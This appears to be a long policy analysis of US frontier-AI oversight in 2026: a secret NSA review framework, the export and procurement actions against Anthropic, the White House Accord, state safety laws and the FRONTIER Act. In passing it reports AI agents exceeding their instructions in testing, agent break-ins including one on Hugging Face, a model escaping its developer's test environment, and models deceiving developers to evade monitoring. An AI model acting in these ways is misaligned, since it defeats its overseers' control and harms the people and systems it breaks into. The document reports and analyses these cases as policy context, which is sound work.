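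Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's findings, or even disclose that the review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, because Altman mentioned it in an interview. He called the process "productive" and said that close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models became more capable. His remarks don't show whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model, how long the review took or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

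In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy also favors large companies, which had been able to read the rules, while open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run, had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer that doesn't know the rules can't plan a launch around them.

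The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December, but the administration has taken other steps, mostly outside it. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) go beyond their instructions during training or testing. Under these practices, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should give agents only the access a task needs, plan how to shut them down, and restart them only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies also ask developers to report incidents and near misses voluntarily.

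This guidance applies before release and covers loss of control, which the June order leaves out. But it only advises developers on how to run their own tests, so it doesn't widen the class of models that the government reviews. Under the separate White House Accord, six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) explains. Another draft order would create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but it has stalled inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

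### What CAISI can do

CAISI's agreements with developers predate the June order and cover more kinds of danger. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised access to each company's major new models before and after public release. CAISI uses such access to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which expects the new reviews to build on this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests. They also left out some frontier developers. In May 2026 NIST announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models for testing, but by the day of the cancelled signing the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website.

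The unit is also short of money and leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Sanger (2026) calls it a "bit player" in the current debates in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*.

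CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of models, which included a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with frontier American models. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly ordered the halt days after Trump signed the June order. Members of Congress began asking about it in August. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political pressure will soften findings about companies the president favours. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. Outsiders have little way to tell which view is right while the findings stay private.

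CAISI still produces some technical work. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with CAISI about chemistry knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a dangerous purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government therefore has chemical tests it can use, but the June order doesn't provide for developers to submit models because of their chemistry capabilities.

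### How much of this needs to be secret?

The government has good reasons to classify the tests themselves. A model that has seen the questions in training will score well even if it lacks the ability they test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this point to FedScoop about DualChem, whose data the company also withholds. Publishing the NSA's cyber tests might also show attackers which techniques the agency considers most dangerous. De Mooy, one of the framework's sharper critics, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and classify some technical details.

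De Mooy objects that the secrecy covers far more than the tests. For decades, American export rules have publicly specified which products need scrutiny, for example by encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A company could work out its duties without learning how the government breaks codes. De Mooy proposes the same approach for AI. The government would publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, perhaps with training compute as a first filter, so that a developer could predict before a training run ended whether its model would need one. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the American approach with that of the European Union, which already publishes its criteria.

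Because review is voluntary, a developer can avoid it by not applying, so publishing the threshold gives developers little extra help in avoiding review. It would be a serious concern in a compulsory system, where developers could use the published threshold to stay just below it.

Secrecy about the review procedure is even harder to justify. The order allows "up to thirty days" but, as the GPT-5.6 case showed, doesn't define when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it runs out. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. She also wants written decisions and a right of appeal. The order provides neither, and under its closing provisions, it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. These changes wouldn't reveal any test questions,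 and neither would annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

The choice of partners may matter most to other businesses. About 100 organisations had approved access by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for joining them. A bank or security firm that gets a powerful model weeks early can fix its systems and build products before its competitors have seen it. Officials can therefore favour some businesses over others, even if they intend only to protect infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which seems the easiest reform that doesn't involve anything classified.

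The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The Federation's proposal would also bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests, while leaving the final decision with the agencies. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

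### Why make it voluntary?

The practical argument for a voluntary scheme is speed. Mythos appeared in April and a framework existed by August, whereas Congress might have taken years to pass a law. Officials can also revise the tests as models improve, without asking legislators to amend a law. The benefits for developers include closer security cooperation with agencies that know a great deal about hacking, and being able to tell customers that the government has reviewed a model. There is also a legal reason to make the scheme voluntary, because a president can't impose new duties on companies by order unless an existing statute grants that power. President Biden used one such statute, the Defense Production Act, when his 2023 order required developers to share safety test results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*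 (2026).

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary pledges that companies made to Biden in July 2023, told Sanger that the White House recognised even then that pledges alone wouldn't be enough. The Congressional Research Service says the present scheme could fall short if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too brief to find the danger. Funding is another weakness, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

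OpenAI's cooperation shows that a company with American customers, a planned share sale and much to lose from a dispute with Washington will usually take part. The scheme has far less influence over a foreign developer that publishes its weights. DeepSeek has no obvious reason to give the NSA 30 days of access to its next model, and once anyone can download that model, American hospitals and banks will get it at the same time as their attackers.

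## What can the US President compel without a new law?

The review scheme of June 2026 depends on developers' consent, but the president can also use laws that Congress passed before frontier AI existed. These laws cover sensitive exports, military purchasing, industrial production and deceptive business practices. In 2026 the administration used an export law to take a model off the market worldwide within hours, and a purchasing law to shut its developer out of defence work. None of these laws gives officials a general power to demand safety tests or block a release, so officials have to fit AI into categories that Congress designed for other things.

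### The export order against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in the Glasswing programme. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

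Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Some of Anthropic's own employees met that description, as did many users on American soil, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't set up a nationality check that fast, so Americans lost access too, although the letter didn't forbid serving them. A company that had already verified its users' status could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving citizens and lawful residents, so another such order might not cut off all users.

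The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that said the threat was overstated.

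Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards used before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account isn't conclusive, since the company is describing its own product and a strong safeguard can still have a gap that matters. The argument that this gap mattered rests on an evaluation that outsiders can't read.

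### The terms of the withdrawal

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government could approve its few users by name. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that it says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The filter also increases the number of harmless coding requests that are blocked.

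Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes from a copy seen by Reuters, lists three undertakings. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", and to report malicious activity. The second undertaking gives officials some say over models that Anthropic hasn't built yet. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promises government evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its staff, and computing power for government tests and research.

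In the letter, Commerce reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter doesn't define a breach and doesn't promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms have not been disclosed, so customers can't judge how likely another shutdown is.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to privately notify a company that particular transactions need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic used the same form but covered every foreign national.

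Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this second concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending the regulation to everyone abroad, whatever their country or purpose. The regulation seems hard to apply to a law office in Canada, for example.

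The harder problem for Commerce is that users receive only the model's answers, while its weights stay on the developer's servers. American law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot's answer qualifies as a release. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 also put remote use of cloud software outside the export rules.

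Commerce could reply that access does give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can distil a model by asking it enough questions. Anthropic itself has complained about such distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that if sharing object code doesn't count as a release despite that possibility, sharing a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as one just because they can be used for distillation. The comparison favours Anthropic but isn't decisive, because distillation may recover more of what makes a product valuable than working back from object code does.

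A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote access. This suggests that the department lacks the power today, although legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers an agency already has. Other existing laws don't fully fill the gap. The emergency sanctions law, for example, reaches some cloud services but bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could publish a general control on models above some technical threshold, which would at least let every developer know whether its models were covered. But the department would still have to show that using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

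Courts may never resolve the legal doubts about this power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the challenged order a week later. Developers have little incentive to sue, because Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. The power therefore remains available to the government.

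Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't use the review route in the June order. He also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. So if a company declines a voluntary review, the government can threaten it with an order that one department can issue alone. But an export order can't make a developer run a test or hand over the results, and it doesn't stop American staff from using a dangerous model inside the company.

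### Excluding a company from government work

The government can also refuse to buy a product and bar its contractors from using it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

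Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. The Pentagon then had 180 days to remove the company's products, and contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work. The label usually applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and this was reportedly the first time the government had publicly given it to an American company (News Anyway, 2026).

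Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results differ. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under a military procurement law. That law defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that a supplier openly enforcing its contract did not fit that definition. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

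On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulated how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The judges also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the ban.

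Judge Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should mean something similarly hostile. Her reading seems more natural. National Law Review points out that under the majority's reading, a software company could count as a security risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that Hegseth had announced the result first and found the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive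 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the California victory does little to help contractors in practice.

The designation doesn't stop Anthropic from selling to anyone outside government work. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. Government contractors may face more risk. For instance, it is unclear whether a defence supplier can still use accounting software that runs on Claude, and some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

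Procurement law can also weaken safety measures. The Pentagon punished Anthropic because its model refused too many military uses, and three months later Commerce restricted the company because a newer model apparently didn't refuse enough requests that could help hackers. A developer therefore can't satisfy both departments simply by making its models more cautious.

### The lapsed duty to report

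In Executive Order 14110, President Biden used a third law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to get information from developers. The Act lets the president give government orders priority in factories and demand information about industries that matter for national defence. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their training activities, their safety test results and how they protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

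This requirement made disclosure compulsory but gave officials no power to delay a release. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later. The order let officials demand safety information directly, which they can't do under the export and procurement laws. A later president could try this again if Congress has renewed the Act, since most of its powers expire without renewal. Developers might then argue in court that a law about industrial capacity doesn't cover routine reports on software.

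### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. By October 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The inquiry followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, including an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.

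Deception is easier for the FTC to prove than unfairness, because the agency can compare a company's public claims about its safeguards with its internal documents. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. That standard is a poor fit for an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test, because the model may have no customers yet and the victim may be another technology company. The FTC also usually acts after the harm. It can demand records and go to court to stop an unlawful practice, but it has no routine power to examine a model before launch.

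Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competitors. He and Trump say they will enforce existing law strictly, which fits the administration's general preference for old statutes over new ones.

### From the 2023 pledges to the White House Accord

The White House has asked companies to promise safety measures that no current federal law requires. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and more joined that September, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. The pledges had no enforcement procedure or regular outside check.

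The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is more concerned with who checks the work. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The document is one page long and, in the summary by Crowell & Moring, asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or gaining access they shouldn't have.
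2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes them when they don't.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The third and fourth layers are an improvement on 2023, because bad news can reach directors without passing through the managers responsible for it. But the auditor works for the company, and the Accord lets each company design the controls that the auditor will check. The agreement isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

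The Super Intelligence Force deals with the signatories for the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Baker Botts, its tasks include considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Its influence comes mainly from its members' other jobs. Ferguson, for instance, helps run a body that negotiates with the companies his agency is investigating.

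On 3 December the Force met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls should follow by 31 January 2027. In a weaker commitment, the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

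The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure the companies against. The dates also cover hiring people and holding meetings, but CNA's report gives no deadline for completing an audit and mentions no duty to publish one. A company could therefore meet every milestone while the public learns nothing about its models.

### What could make a broken promise enforceable?

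The Accord has no penalty of its own, so anyone who wants to enforce it needs another law. The obvious candidate is the FTC's ban on deception. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and no such auditor exists, the FTC can pursue it for making a false claim. This route can be slow. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted a binding FTC order. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

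Deception law works best on precise promises. The public can check whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but whether its controls are "proper" is a matter of opinion. Companies therefore have a reason to make their next promises vaguer.

Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue a company that misleads shareholders about its safety controls in a way that matters to the share price. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia sell shares to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic have confidentially filed to do so. The Accord's board committee could help shareholders, because directors who receive an auditor's written warning can't easily say later that they didn't know. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, though they rarely win.

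The government could also write the Accord's four steps into its purchasing contracts. A company that didn't follow them would breach its contract, and one that knowingly lied about them to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Private customers could ask for similar terms. Spencer Fane already advises businesses to get written assurance from AI suppliers that they face no pending export action, and businesses could ask for assurance about audits too. But contracts only bind companies that want the business, and Anthropic has done well without the Pentagon's business.

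Under Lutnick's letter, Commerce can act more quickly if Anthropic breaks its undertakings, because it can bring back the licence requirement without first going to court. This is the most direct sanction attached to any of these promises, but it applies to only one company, its terms are undisclosed, and it rests on a doubtful reading of export law. An official who alone decides what counts as a breach could also threaten to bring back the requirement in an unrelated dispute.

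Antitrust law might give a company a legal reason not to keep a joint promise to slow down. The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly and set standards, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Defense Production Act offers a partial remedy, since it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against antitrust claims. The published summaries of the Accord don't mention this procedure.

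It would be simpler for legislators to attach penalties to the same four steps. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

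## What have US states enacted, and what is before Congress?

California, New York and Illinois have put legal penalties behind promises like those in the Accord. Their laws require the largest frontier developers to explain how they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer must assess its model and publish the results before releasing it, but does not need a license. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, and much of its work on AI has been about whether states should be allowed to have such laws.

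### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those above both the 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue thresholds. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

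A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for these risks, and follow it. By the day it releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

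Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides which limits to keep in it. Suppose a framework promises not to release any model that gives a beginner real help with a pathogen, and the developer finds that it has built one. Releasing the model would break the framework, but the developer could change the framework first. SB 53 only requires it to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

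New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses similar size thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this clause. Even the original version wouldn't have let an official refuse a release in advance, because the attorney general would have had to go to court.

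Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026 to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill's main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Kwon and Casper found no independent check in the California or New York law, so both states largely rely on developers to report truthfully.

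In 2026 California considered two bills on who should check AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. The original version of SB 813, from 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that developers whose models passed get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill originally included a power to block a model's release.

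### The fight over preemption

Congress can override state law, and Republican leaders have tried several times to have it do so for AI. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November President Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on such laws into the annual defence bill or pass it separately (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

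Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to form a task force with only one job, fighting state AI laws in court. A state whose AI rules the administration judges "onerous" also can't receive money from the part of a federal broadband fund that isn't meant for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which concerns automated decisions in areas such as hiring. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

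In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The legal theory is untested, but a lawsuit can achieve its aim without a ruling, as one did in Colorado.

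In Utah, the administration needed only a letter to stop HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had much the same size thresholds, reporting deadline and duty to publish a safety plan as SB 53, and added a child protection plan for large chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which takes the quotation from The Next Web. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia says he withdrew it. The bill included no power to stop a model, so the White House can hardly have been objecting to licensing.

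In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Around then, House leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Neither the framework nor the executive order has displaced any state law by itself.

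On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

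Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group ARI, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. A letter from 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the clause to challenge other kinds of state measures in court. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

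Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

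This argument is weaker for frontier safety, where three states have laws and all of them start at 10^26. A company can meet both the California and the New York deadline by reporting every incident within 72 hours. There is a better reason for a federal law, which is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. Even Fiefia agrees that the federal government should handle such risks, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. (California has nothing against preemption in principle. SB 53 stops the state's own cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

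### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into smaller bills so that each could go to the right committee. The part on frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties.

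As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report at each release; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within three years | A published safety framework, an annual compliance audit, registration, and quarterly reports on internal use |
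| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending within three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The June draft used $500 million in revenue as its main test. The new test also counts AI spending, though a laboratory that spends billions but has no sales would still stay out of the upper tiers. The bill also partly settles how to count compute, by adding the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run.

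A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they have good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill was meant for cases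 like that week's news of a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The fines are much higher than California's. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a company that left its framework unpublished for a year could owe up to $365 million. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could sue.

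### Two kinds of outside check

The annual audit for large developers checks whether a company followed its framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage.

Very large developers would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, cover internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. It would apply a form of cost-benefit analysis, in which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and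 size of each.

Unlike any of the state laws, this sets a standard that a model can fail. It is also very hard to apply. Nobody has good data on the probability that a given model will help kill 50 people, and a verifier who expects AI to cure diseases could justify quite a lot of risk, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalizes a developer that misses these steps or misleads the government, but not one that ignores the recommended repairs. Commerce's regulations could, however, make some repairs compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours.

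The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps few firms would take the job. The main remaining check on verifiers would be the risk of losing their licence, which the government must revoke if models they approved turn out to lack adequate precautions.

If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the regulations would be due at the end of August, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The largest companies would have to retain a licensed verifier within a year of the first verifier's licence, so perhaps by late 2028. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal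 replacements are ready. That seems a modest request, since there could otherwise be a year or more with neither state nor federal rules in force.

### The emergency order

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on fresh findings. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully breaking one would be a crime.

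Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June came with none of these protections. The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export law if they gave a different reason, such as use by a foreign military.

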